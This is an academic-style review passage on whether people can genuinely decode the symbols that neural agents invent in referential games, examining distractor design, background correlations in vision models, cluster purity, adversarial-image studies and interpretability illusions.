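These accuracies are for concepts from training. In both collections, the game with the highest accuracy produced the poorest match with concepts. On new concepts, accuracy in the concept game fell to 75% for shapes and 73% for birds, so those agents had not learned a fully general code either.

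The near-zero match in the reference game could come from the measure itself, which treats every distinct message as unrelated to all others. If the sender described red triangles as "red triangle, top left" and "red triangle, bottom right", the code would score low even though a person could easily understand it.

Mu and Goodman's transfer test counts against that explanation. They let agents trained on the reference game play the concept game without more training. The agents scored 50% on shapes, which is chance, and 56% on birds. Agents trained on the concept game scored 83% on shapes and 82% on birds when they switched to the reference game. The failure on shapes may be partly due to the unfamiliar task of describing a mixed set, but it provides no evidence that the messages conveyed "red" or "triangle" in a form the receiver could use for other objects.

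The concept game comes closer to requiring a shared concept than anything else in these experiments, because the receiver must apply the message to examples that the sender never saw. But people chose which pictures belonged together, so the agents did not come up with the concepts on their own, and some of their agreement with human categories comes from the training, as it does with naming lessons.

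Better-matched codes can also be hard for people to read. In one concept game, the message for "yellow triangle" combined symbols from the messages for "yellow" and "triangle". The message for "green triangle" used symbols from "green" but none from "triangle", so someone who had learned the symbols for "triangle" would not have found them there.

### Later work on distractors and reconstruction

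Theory and experiment both suggest that the choice of distractors affects what agents learn to say. Ben Zion and colleagues show that if distractors never share the target's label, the reward favours messages that follow the labels. The agents can then win every round with one message per label, so they don't need to learn finer distinctions. If the distractors always share the target's label, the reward favours different messages for pictures with the same label, because a symbol for "dog" doesn't help identify the target when every picture shows a dog.

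*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* offers a partial test. Its agents learned to pick a photograph from ten candidates, and a translation program turned their messages into English without any paired examples. The researchers scored each translation with BLEU, which measures how much its wording overlaps with human captions on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Distractors in training | Accuracy with ten candidates | Translation score |
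|---|---|---|
| Other categories, one photograph from each | 78% | 9.2 |
| Random photographs | 80% | 6.9 |
| Same broad category, such as a cow for a giraffe | 77% | 6.1 |
| Same category, such as another giraffe | 71% | 7.4 |

Translation worked best with distractors from other categories, as the theory suggests. But codes from the giraffe-against-giraffe game were no harder to translate than those from the game with random distractors, which fits the theory less well. These agents used a vision network pretrained on ImageNet labels, which may have kept categories in the code even when the game did not reward encoding them. All the scores were low in absolute terms, and the translations captured the main objects better than the details.

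Zhang found that training agents on data that require more symbols to identify the target leads them to use more symbols effectively. Researchers have continued to develop Mu and Goodman's approach. For example, *CtD* (2026) combines their multi-target games with the ordinary referential game.

Recent work also complicates the case for reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) studies a pair of networks that in effect play a reconstruction game in English. One describes a language model's internal activations, and the other rebuilds the activations from the description. The descriptions are meant to help people monitor the model.

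Denamganaï used the rebuilding network as a judge to test whether true descriptions of the activations could be distinguished from false ones. The network ranked the true description above a description of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the true description by a single false claim, the network ranked the true one higher only 60.2% of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is not clearly better than the 50% expected by chance.

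Rewording the descriptions made little difference to the judge, so a private code hidden in the English is unlikely to explain the failure. Denamganaï instead points to the training, which never required a description to rule out a close alternative. No people took part, but a similar problem could affect a human test. If the candidate pictures were very different, participants could pick the right one every time even if the message contained a false detail.

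### What to look up about the training

The agents' own accuracy is a poor guide to whether people and agents share concepts. In the experiments by Dessì and colleagues, the pair that won most often with ordinary photographs, at 92.8%, had symbols with no detectable link to categories. Before trusting a human accuracy, a reader should look for the following in the description of the training:

- Whether the sender and receiver saw identical pictures. If they did, fine details of the image could have identified the target. Separately altered copies make this harder, and different examples of the same concept make it harder still.
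- How the experimenters chose the distractors for training, which may differ from those in the human test. Tucker and colleagues always used a distractor from another class, so their agents had no need to distinguish one dog from another.
- Whether the receiver had to pick out one picture, rebuild it, or apply the message to new examples. Only the last of these directly rewards a rule that carries over to other members of a category.
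- Where human labels entered the training. They may have come through a pretrained vision network, naming lessons, a reward based on classes or the choice of sets. Labels make a real match with human categories more likely, but they also mean that the game may not have produced it.
- How the trained agents perform on cropped or recoloured pictures. A steep drop suggests that they rely on details that people would ignore.
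- Whether any score for the match between symbols and categories corrects for chance, or at least comes with the score of a shuffled code.

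## Checking whether the symbols follow correlations in the image collection

Most photographs of dolphins also show water. A symbol that tracks dolphins and a symbol that tracks water will therefore appear with mostly the same pictures, and neither has to depend on low-level features. This matters for one of Lazaridou and colleagues' two examples of successful human decoding, in which the sender produced "dolphin" for a stretch of sea and all ten participants picked the sea.

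### Two explanations for "dolphin"

Lazaridou and colleagues compare the sender's choice to shifts of meaning in human languages. On this view, the sender stretched the word "dolphin" to cover the place where dolphins live. The sender had only 100 words, all names for concrete objects, so a person limited to the same words might have done the same. The researchers say that communication very often succeeded through links of this kind, but they base this on looking at examples and give no count, so it isn't clear how much of the 68% accuracy such links explain.

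The rival explanation is that the sender never separated the animal from its surroundings. It learned the word from labelled photographs of dolphins, and its training favoured any feature that predicted the label. Blue water would have predicted it well. In that case, the sender didn't extend the word's meaning to a picture of the sea, because the picture already had the feature that the symbol followed. The same could be true of "fence" for a patch of land, since photographs of fences usually include the ground around them.

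Both explanations predict the same human choice, because participants know that dolphins live in the sea and would make that choice whatever rule the sender followed.

The explanations lead to different predictions for other pictures. Suppose the target is an empty sea and the distractor is a dolphin lying on the deck of a ship. A speaker who knew what dolphins are would avoid the word "dolphin" because it fits the distractor better. A sender that was responding to blue water would still use it, and the participant would pick the wrong picture. People who call a monarch "the crown" can tell monarchs from crowns, but Lazaridou and colleagues do not report whether their sender could tell dolphins from water.

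A network can link an object to a place without confusing the two. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports a test of LLaVA, a model that takes pictures and text. Shown a single object with the background removed, LLaVA named the original scene 58.6% of the time and some plausible scene 85.5%. It also recognised objects better without their backgrounds (71%) than with them (62%). But LLaVA had learned from a lot of text, whereas the sender in the dolphin study had only VGG's features, the object labels and the game.

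### How much vision models rely on backgrounds

There is good evidence that networks trained on ImageNet, as VGG was, use backgrounds to recognise objects. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and removed the objects. Networks trained on the remaining backgrounds named the class of the missing object 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

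The researchers also cut out objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Networks trained on the full ImageNet collection were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from another picture of the object's own class. Both versions were cut and pasted, so editing flaws can't explain the gap. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found a background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's.

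This reliance seems to come from regularities in the photographs. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy fell to 15% on backgrounds alone and rose by 17.3 points on mismatched pictures.

Newer networks show the same tendency. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 vision models on objects placed in scenes that ranged from closely related to unrelated. Every model became less accurate as the scene became less related to the object, dropping about 9 to 19 points in total. When given only the background, with the object painted out, six representative models still identified the right object out of 1,000 possible classes 13.3% of the time. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, compared with 2.9% expected by chance.

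This study measured relatedness with trained image classifiers. When Bersch and colleagues measured it from word meanings instead, the curves had a different shape. The steady decline therefore applies to similarity as measured by the classifiers, which may not match a person's idea of what belongs in a scene.

#### Objects without their usual surroundings, and the reverse

The stretch of sea is an example of surroundings without the object. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested such cases by asking models whether a given object was present in pictures with and without something that typically appears alongside it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. On ImageNet photographs, Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, recognised objects 97.0% of the time with the companion and 83.3% without it. When the object was absent, the companion raised the rate of false reports from 1.9% to 18.8%.

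These figures are for the most influential companion of each object, so a typical companion would have less effect. Even for these companions, the model correctly answered that the object was absent in about four out of five pictures. The sender in the dolphin study, however, could not answer "no dolphin". It had to use one of its 100 words, so a weak link between water and dolphins could have been enough to make "dolphin" the best available word, even if none fit well.

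A smaller test by Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, found a much larger effect. They took 50 yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs and changed the object in each question so that the scene suggested the wrong answer. For example, they asked about a sheep in a rural scene that contained only a cow. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 100 on the original questions and about 61 on the new ones, on a scale where guessing would give around 50. Li and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the mismatch between object and scene, because the photographs stayed the same. But some of the new objects may have been harder to see. On a set of 2,000 such questions, GPT-5 scored 79.

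#### Right answers for the wrong reason

Reliance on the background is easiest to miss when it produces correct answers. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) studied CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. They blocked out parts of each picture to find which parts its answer depended on. In one example, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water rather than from the bird.

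Agarwal and colleagues also give evidence that backgrounds don't explain all of CLIP's mistakes. They traced only 9.1% of its mistakes on ImageNet to the background, while 46.6% were confusions between similar things, such as two species of ape. Another test, CounterAnimal, is a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animals. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as split into typical and untypical surroundings, with polar bears on grass among the untypical ones. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), all the CLIP models tested on it lost more than 5 points on the untypical pictures. But Agarwal and colleagues note that the two groups of pictures also differ in other ways, such as the flamingos' poses, so backgrounds may not explain the whole drop.

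The 9.1% is a share of mistakes, so it leaves out cases like the water ouzel, which was not a mistake. A network that recognised every dolphin by the water would make few errors on a collection where dolphins are always in water. Researchers have to change the backgrounds to measure how much a network relies on them. When Agarwal and colleagues did so with an image editor, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. The drop was almost zero for some of the 33 kinds of object and more than 50 points for others, so evidence about one symbol may not apply to another.

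None of these studies tested the sender that produced "dolphin". They show that networks commonly do what the rival explanation describes, but the size of the effects suggests that most networks use the object as well as its surroundings.

### A symbol that tracks water

An example shows how misleading human accuracy can be. Suppose a collection contains dolphins and other animals, and that 90% of the dolphins and 10% of the other animals are in water. Every pair shows one dolphin and one other animal, and each is equally likely to be the target. The sender looks only at the target. It sends symbol 7 if the target is in water and symbol 3 if it is on land.

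A participant sees a few examples and reads 7 as "dolphin" and 3 as "some other animal". When the target is a dolphin, the participant is right if the dolphin is in water, which is 90% of the time. When the target is another animal, the participant is right if that animal is on land, which is also 90% of the time. If a is the share of dolphins in water and b is the share of other animals in water, then

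accuracy = ½ + (a − b)/2

For ordinary pairs this gives ½ + (0.9 − 0.1)/2, or 90%. If water is equally common with both kinds of animal, a and b are equal and accuracy is 50%. If the experimenter reverses the pattern, so that 10% of dolphins and 90% of other animals are in water, accuracy falls to 10%.

The trained receiver has learned to associate 7 with water. It picks the right picture whenever only one of the two animals is in water and guesses otherwise. The table compares it with the participant and with another participant whose sender actually uses 7 for dolphins.

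| Pairs | Dolphins in water | Other animals in water | Person, symbol tracks water | Trained receiver, symbol tracks water | Person, symbol tracks dolphins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 10% | 90% | 91% | 100% |
| Unrelated | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Reversed | 10% | 90% | 10% | 91% | 100% |

The person and the receiver do almost equally well on ordinary pairs, so their scores on those pairs don't show whether they read the symbol in the same way. On reversed pairs, the receiver still scores 91%, while the person scores only 10%. Because 10% is far below chance, the person must be consistently following a different rule.

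Mistakes on ordinary pairs can also reveal the difference, because the person goes wrong exactly when a target breaks the pattern, as with a dolphin on a deck or a horse in a river. If a published study lists the wrong answers, a reader can check whether they cluster on targets in unusual surroundings.

Real symbols may follow both features to some extent. If a symbol tracked the dolphin in half of the trials and the water in the other half, the three accuracies would be 95%, 75% and 55%. The person's accuracy would never fall below chance, and only its decline from one set of pairs to the next would show that the symbol partly tracked the water.

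Results from vision models tested on Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds, resemble this mixed case. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised waterbirds 88.3% of the time on water and 70.1% on land, and landbirds 99.1% of the time on land and 90.5% on water. A high average accuracy can hide poor performance on one combination of bird and background. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a version of CLIP averaged 90.8% accuracy on the collection but only 44.9% on the worst of the four combinations.

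Researchers can also run the reversed case with unedited photographs. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes training a classifier to tell apart two similar animals that each appear in only one kind of setting, then testing it with the settings swapped.

### The animal–vehicle pairs

In the map study by Tucker and colleagues, the two unlabelled classes were always one animal and one vehicle, a distinction the researchers had built into the reward. Of the 45 possible pairs of the ten classes, 24 combine an animal with a vehicle, 15 combine two animals and 6 combine two vehicles. The human test used only 4 of the 24 mixed pairs. If participants had learned only to separate animals from vehicles, they would still have scored 70% on mixed pairs, but they would have guessed on a pair such as deer and horse. Their accuracy would have been about 61% on pairs drawn at random from all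 45.

Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. It tested trained agents, rather than people, on two classes they had never seen, again one animal and one vehicle. The messages were English class names that a language model had converted to numbers. The agents scored 58% with the exact class name and 60% with only the word "animal" or "vehicle". For the eight classes they already knew, replacing the exact name with the broader word lowered the score from 93% to 61%. So the exact name helped a great deal only when the agents had to distinguish familiar classes.

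These agents used fixed symbols and did only slightly better than chance on new classes, so the comparison with the human test is loose. Still, their results show that success on such pairs requires no knowledge of deer or trucks.

The layout of the maps is also weak evidence of what the agents saw in the pictures. Because the reward favoured grouping the animal symbols together, the agents could have arranged the dots this way even if they recognised deer by the forest and ships by the sea. The 70% result is evidence that people could often read a two-group layout, but not that people and agents share a finer concept.

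### What cluster purity measures

Researchers often support claims about meaning with a score they can compute without participants. One such score is cluster purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category for their symbol. Lazaridou and colleagues measured purity using 20 categories that psychologists had drawn up.

Suppose the sender mostly used symbol 7 for cats, dogs, cows and rifles, and symbol 3 for pistols, swords and horses. Three of the four objects in the first group are mammals, and two of the three in the second are weapons, so the purity is 5 out of 7, or 71%.

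Purity tends to rise with the number of symbols, and a code with a separate symbol for every object would score 100%. In the basic game, a sender that used 58 symbols had a purity of 46%, while randomly reassigning its symbols would have given 19%. Senders with 10 symbols scored 32% and 35%. Senders with only two symbols, which seemed to separate living from non-living things, scored about 20%.

The figure for two symbols is low partly because two groups can have at most two largest categories. Even a perfect division into living and non-living things would leave most objects outside those two categories, so the 20% figure doesn't show that the division was poor.

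The comparison with chance is also doubtful. A purity of 20% with two groups is possible only if the largest category contains at least 10% of the objects. Any sorting, even a random one, has a purity at least as high as that category's share. The two-symbol codes therefore beat chance by at most 10 percentage points, although the paper reports 15. In a later version of the game, the researchers report 23% for a two-symbol code, 7 points above chance, which is more plausible.

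#### Why purity above chance is expected

The sender with 58 symbols received VGG's final-layer scores, so its input already reflected human labels. Networks trained on such labels also tend to place related classes close together, even though the labels don't show which classes are related. Bersch and colleagues found this in the weights of ten image classifiers, where "hen" was close to other birds and "holster" was close to weapons.

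Almost any smooth division of this space would keep many birds together and many weapons together. Beating a random assignment of symbols therefore shows that the code depends on VGG's features. Finding out what the game added would require comparing the trained sender with an untrained one, or with an arbitrary division of the same features into as many groups. Lazaridou and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

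Category correlations can also raise purity. If a symbol is used for images with grass, its group will include cows, sheep and horses, and will look like a category of mammals. When models classified images from backgrounds alone, their wrong predictions were often near the right class, which suggests that even a code based entirely on scenery could beat chance.

Purity also leaves out the exceptions that would reveal such a code, because it counts each object only once, under its most frequent symbol. If a water symbol covers 90% of the dolphin pictures, purity assigns dolphins to that symbol and ignores the other 10%. A sender that tracked dolphins perfectly would get the same result for that object.

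### Translating messages by the beliefs they produce

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, offer a more principled way to say what a message means. To translate agents' messages into English without a dictionary or paired examples, they treat two messages as equivalent if both lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the speaker has seen.

For a message z, the belief is the probability of each thing x that the speaker could have seen, given z and the listener's own view c. The mismatch between z and an English phrase w is

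average over situations of Σ p(x | z, c) × log [p(x | z, c) / p(x | w, c)]

The sum runs over everything the speaker could have seen. It is zero when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they diverge. The translator picks the phrase with the smallest mismatch.

This approach separates meaning from success in the game. Andreas and colleagues illustrate the difference with a listener who has to pull one of two levers, depending on whether a shape is large or small. The speaker's language has a word for "hexagon", but the listener's language has only words for "few sides" and "many sides". "Many sides" is the accurate translation, but in their example only "few sides" reliably makes the listener pull the right lever. They prefer the accurate translation because they want people to form true beliefs about the agents. Like the lever pull, a human decoding score records only whether the person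 made the right choice.

In a driving game where two cars had to avoid a collision without seeing each other, a simulated person used translations to guess which of two situations a message came from. It guessed correctly 57% of the time with the method's translations, 50% with random translations, and 45% with translations from a more conventional method.

But comparing beliefs about the world can't separate features that always occur together. Imagine a collection with only two kinds of picture, dolphins in water and horses on land, where the agents use symbol 7 for water. A listener who receives symbol 7 becomes certain that the speaker saw a dolphin in water. The English words "dolphin" and "water" both produce the same belief. Both translations therefore have a mismatch of zero, and the method can't choose between them.

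A picture of a horse in a river would make "water" a better translation than "dolphin", because symbol 7 and "water" would both fit the picture and "dolphin" would not. The method therefore depends on the collection containing such pictures and on the sample including them. If one picture in a hundred breaks the pattern, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such picture.

The model of English used in the comparison may have the same weakness. Andreas and colleagues estimated how people use words by training a network on human descriptions. That network might also learn to predict "dolphin" from blue water, and its error would then appear to confirm a wrong reading of symbol 7.

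The researchers also prove that a good translation reduces the expected reward in the game only slightly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average mismatch is at most D, an ideal listener loses at most √(2D) in expected reward. The mismatch and the reward are averaged over the same distribution of situations, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to a collection in which the horses are in the water and the dolphins are not.

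The same problem can arise in tasks that don't use photographs. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) trained agents to work with people on tasks such as crossing a traffic junction. They warn that the agents' symbols may mix up intentions with locations "in correlated but indirect ways". People still learned those symbols faster than symbols with no meaningful arrangement, which suggests that a code can help a human partner even when each symbol combines several things.

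### Human words also come from correlated experience

One could reasonably object that this standard is unfair to the network. Children, too, see most dolphins in water and most cows in fields when they learn the words, yet nobody concludes that a child who says "dolphin" means blue water. Xiao and colleagues note that adults also use context to recognise objects.

As the objection says, correlated training doesn't determine what a symbol means. CLIP learned from ordinary photographs and still recognised most of the waterbirds on land. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to misleading correlations than simpler classifiers, and larger versions did better than smaller ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) built a benchmark from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of such correlations. The best of 15 models scored only 37.1%, but further training on varied examples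 raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on kinds of correlation that the training had not covered.

The way the child handles exceptions justifies crediting the child with the concept. Most people who know the word "dolphin" will apply it to a dolphin on a truck and not to an empty sea, even if they have never seen either before. Experimenters can test a sender on the same cases. If it passes, its training on correlated images is no reason to deny that it shares the concept. If it fails, the fact that people learn from similar pictures is no reason to think it does.

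The difference may hardly matter for some uses. If a code will only describe pictures from one collection, and dolphins and water always appear together in that collection, someone who reads the water symbol as "dolphin" will make no mistakes. The reading becomes risky when the pictures change, and a person who has seen only the original collection will have no warning.

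## Checking how much the participants' own guessing contributes

A participant in a decoding test has to pick one of the candidates, even if the symbol means nothing to them. The natural strategy is to pick whichever one fits the symbol least badly. The task in the 68% study more or less required this, since participants had to pick the picture more related to an English word. Someone can do well this way without following the sender's rule, or even believing that the symbol suits the picture they chose.

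### The same code with different alternatives

Suppose a network gives the label "volcano" to an abstract picture of a glowing orange curve. A participant has to guess the label from four options but can make out only the orange glow. If the other options are "penguin", "baseball" and "computer keyboard", the participant rules out all three and gets the answer right. If they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", everything on the list can glow orange, so the participant has to pick at random. Changing the other options lowers accuracy from 100% to 25%, although the network, its label and the participant's understanding stay the same.

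The picture and the harder list come from *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), which used them to re-examine a prominent claim that people can guess how machines label pictures.

### Guessing a machine's labels

The claim came from Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. Adversarial images are pictures designed to make a network answer wrongly. Some are abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as a familiar object. Others are ordinary pictures with small changes that make the network misidentify them. The researchers who created the patterns had called some of them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and Zhou and Firestone tested this on people.

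They told participants that a machine had looked at each picture and sometimes gave surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. This is close to a decoding test, with the machine's label in place of the symbol. Seven of the eight experiments began with 200 participants each, and the last with 400. Zhou and Firestone gave the average agreement with the machine only for the first experiment, and Dujmović and colleagues later calculated it for all of them:

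| Pictures | Options | Chance level | Average agreement | Participants above chance | Pictures above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Machine's label and a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% | 94% |
| Patterns | Machine's first and second choices | 50% | 62% | 91% | 71% |
| Patterns | 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 88% | 79% |
| Patterns, with the question "What is this?" | 48 labels | 2% | 10% | 90% | 81% |
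| Coloured static | Eight pictures for one label | 12.5% | 29% | 81% | 100% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits | 11% | 16% | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with an altered patch | Machine's label and a random one | 50% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | Machine's label and a random one | 50% | 60% | 83% | 78% |

Zhou and Firestone emphasised the last two columns. They concluded that human intuition is a more reliable guide to machines' mistakes than people had thought, and that humans and machines give weight to some of the same image features.

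Dujmović and colleagues object that those columns are a poor measure of how much people agreed with the machine. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, blind guessing produces one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had exactly one. By that method, 45% of participants who guessed blindly would count as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the pictures.

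A separate reanalysis, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), applied a stricter standard to the first experiment. It counted a participant or picture as above chance only if luck was not a plausible explanation for the result. 81% of participants and 85% of pictures met that standard, compared with 98% and 94% in the original analysis. These are still large majorities, so people were clearly getting some information from the pictures.

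#### Where the agreement came from

Dujmović and colleagues then looked at the 48 patterns one by one. A few looked like the object in their label. The pattern labelled "chainlink fence" was recognisably one, and people agreed with the machine's label. Other patterns had a feature that suited the label but also suited several others, such as the repeating rectangles in "computer keyboard". For 21 of the 48, agreement was at or below chance. The machine's label was people's most common choice for only about a quarter of the patterns, and on average it ranked ninth or tenth.

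That ranking is roughly what elimination would produce. Someone who narrowed the 48 labels down to ten, always keeping the right one, and then guessed would score 10%. But the same person would score about 90% when choosing between the right label and one random alternative, and participants scored only 74%. They must therefore have narrowed down the labels much better for some patterns than for others.

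Dujmović and colleagues tested the effect of the options directly by showing participants ten of the patterns with four labels for each. One group of 100 people picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were random. Another group of 100 picked it 28.5% of the time when the researchers had chosen alternatives that shared a visible feature with the pattern, as in the volcano example. Chance was 25% in both groups.

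Under the formula for coarse codes, a reader who can only sort labels into two equally large groups would score 47% with four random options, so the higher figure, 49.8%, requires little more than one broad distinction. The network, by contrast, was more than 99% confident in its label when choosing among all 1,000 of its possible answers, including the competing ones.

Participants' success also depended on which pattern they saw. For each of the ten labels, Dujmović and colleagues took five patterns that the network classified with similar confidence and asked 100 people which looked most and least like the named object. New participants scored well above chance on the patterns judged most similar and below chance on those judged least similar. If people and the network had shared a concept of a penguin, for example, they should have agreed whichever penguin pattern was shown.

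When participants had to say which of three newly made pictures of coloured static contained a given object, agreement was no longer significantly above chance for any picture.

To check whether these patterns only exposed the quirks of one network, the researchers selected 20 patterns that at least nine of ten different networks labelled the same way. People again did better than chance when the alternatives were random and worse than chance when they were competitive. So even when networks agree on a label, people may not choose it.

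#### Firestone's reply

The journal *eLife* published Firestone's signed review of the paper with the response from Dujmović and colleagues. Firestone pointed out that average agreement was above chance in every one of the original experiments, even by the critics' preferred measure, which was enough to refute the description "totally unrecognizable". He also noted that the original paper had already suggested that participants might be making educated guesses, and that it never claimed people would prefer the machine's label to all 999 others.

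Firestone objected most sharply to the competing labels. The researchers have human eyes, so it was no surprise that labels they thought fit a pattern well also tempted other people. He called this almost a form of "double-dipping".

Dujmović and colleagues accepted that their findings were consistent with the modest conclusion, and they withdrew the phrase "statistically unsound". They also replaced their original experiment, for which they had picked the least recognisable patterns themselves, with the one based on a poll. But they maintained that Zhou and Firestone had claimed more, that agreement went deeper than superficial features such as colour. Zhou and Firestone's evidence for this was the 62% agreement when people chose between the machine's first- and second-ranked labels. Dujmović and colleagues replied that a network with over 99% confidence in its first label has very little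 in its second, so people may find the second label easy to reject.

Firestone is right that 28.5% is not a fairer measure of human understanding than 49.8%. A researcher who searches hard enough for tempting alternatives can push almost any score below chance. But the difference between the two scores is the important result for the question of shared concepts. The network separated "volcano" from "table lamp" and the participants did not, so what they noticed in the picture was at most part of the network's rule.

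Participants can also eliminate options across trials. In the original experiment with coloured static, the same eight pictures stayed on the screen throughout, and each was the right answer once. Participants who avoided pictures they had already chosen would have had fewer options left near the end. This could account for part of the improvement in their accuracy as they went along, though Zhou and Firestone suggest that familiarity helps people anticipate the machine.

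A machine's rule can differ from the human one without being a shortcut. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new photographs well. Features that people could not see were useful for recognising real objects, and removing them from the training pictures made the networks less accurate. An emergent symbol could likewise follow a reliable regularity that people never use, and so pass many tests for shortcuts without expressing a shared concept.

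### Features that look meaningful

Participants can also find a convincing meaning in examples that have little to do with what the network is tracking. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) encountered this in Google's language model BERT, as they describe in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked at the sentences that produced the highest values for a single neuron, one of the 768 numbers in the model's final summary of a sentence.

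For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In a collection from Wikipedia, they were mostly about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, characters pulled things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who saw only one of these collections would have had a clear and confident interpretation of the neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of random sets. Across four collections, each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns. The team also tested sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 numbers, and both people found a pattern in 82% of them. So single neurons looked no more meaningful than random directions.

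The explanation is partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the ten sentences furthest in any direction tend to be neighbours and to resemble each other. The ten northernmost houses in a town may likewise all be Victorian terraces, but "north" doesn't mean "Victorian terrace", and in the next town they may be farms. The four collections of sentences were largely separate in BERT's space, as towns are on a map. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions along which a word became steadily more or less common, so not every pattern is an illusion.

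Experimenters take a similar risk when they teach a newcomer an emergent symbol by showing pictures the sender has used it for. As with cluster purity, even an arbitrary division of a vision network's features may produce groups with a visible theme. The newcomer will see the theme and may apply it successfully to more pictures from the same collection. An example is the component that seemed to stand for black dogs until researchers tried a collection of scenes.

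*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends confirming an interpretation on several datasets. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, adds a causal standard. If a feature corresponds to a concept, strengthening or suppressing it should change the network's behaviour towards that concept. Even an accurate human guess can't show whether this happens.

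#### Dimensions that people can name

Even a feature with a stable, recognisable meaning may differ from the one a person would use. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared how people pick the odd one out of three pictures with how VGG-16 does, a vision network of the type that supplied the input in the early referential games. People made 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. For the network, the researchers calculated which two pictures had the most similar features in each of 20 million sets and counted the third as its choice.

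They then worked out a small number of dimensions, such as "related to food" or "round", that could predict the choices. Predicting people's choices took 68 dimensions, and predicting the network's took 70. Twelve participants named the network's dimensions, and many of the names made sense. Some referred to kinds of things, such as food or technology, and others to appearance, such as "green" or "stringy".

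Two experts who rated every dimension, however, found that most of the human ones concerned what things are, while the network relied much more on how things look or on a mixture of the two. The same was true of four other networks. There were only two raters, but an analysis based on a language model's representations of the dimension names showed a similar pattern.

If a sender's symbol follows the mixed dimension that participants described as green and organic, a person might read it as "vegetable" and still correctly choose broccoli over a hammer. That reading would fail only for a pair such as a carrot and a houseplant, and two candidates drawn at random from a varied collection would rarely be such a pair.

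### Evidence that people and networks converge

People and networks may still have something in common. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that even slight changes designed to mislead a network can influence people's perception too. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge a similar earlier result, from a study that showed people altered pictures for about 70 milliseconds, but note that human accuracy dropped by less than 10% while networks gave wrong answers with high confidence.

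Chen and Bonner (2025) provide broader evidence in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They examined more than 200,000 dimensions from vision networks that differed in their starting weights, design or training task. They scored each dimension on how well the activity of other networks could predict it and, separately, on how well brain activity could, using scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs.

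Dimensions that many networks shared also tended to be easier to predict from brain activity. The correlation between the two scores was 0.61 to 0.68 in the three sets of trained networks. It fell to 0.29 to 0.40 after the researchers controlled for how much of the variation in a network's activity each dimension explained, because widely shared dimensions tend to explain more. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these resembled human brain activity much less, so learning evidently contributed to the match.

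These shared dimensions included kinds of objects as well as simple visual properties. Keeping fewer than ten of them per network hardly reduced the network's overall similarity to the brain. So when a person correctly decodes a symbol, the person and the network are quite possibly responding to the same thing.

But the same study found that most dimensions were specific to one network and had little or no counterpart in the brain scans. We therefore can't tell from the overall similarity between brains and networks whether a particular symbol depends on a shared dimension or one specific to a network. The reward in a referential game doesn't favor the shared dimensions, because the sender's partner is another network.

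### Outsiders reading human conventions

A study of communication between people helps to show how much an outsider can normally guess. When two people repeatedly describe the same odd shapes to each other, they settle on short nicknames that suit the two of them. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues tested how well other people understand such descriptions in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025). The original groups had described 12 tangrams, abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces, over six rounds. Sixty newcomers then read messages from the first and last rounds and picked the tangram they thought the group was describing.

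The newcomers were right 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% expected by chance. The original partners did better, as in earlier studies. Boyce and colleagues mention a 1987 experiment in which eavesdroppers could often identify the target even when the speakers were trying to conceal it.

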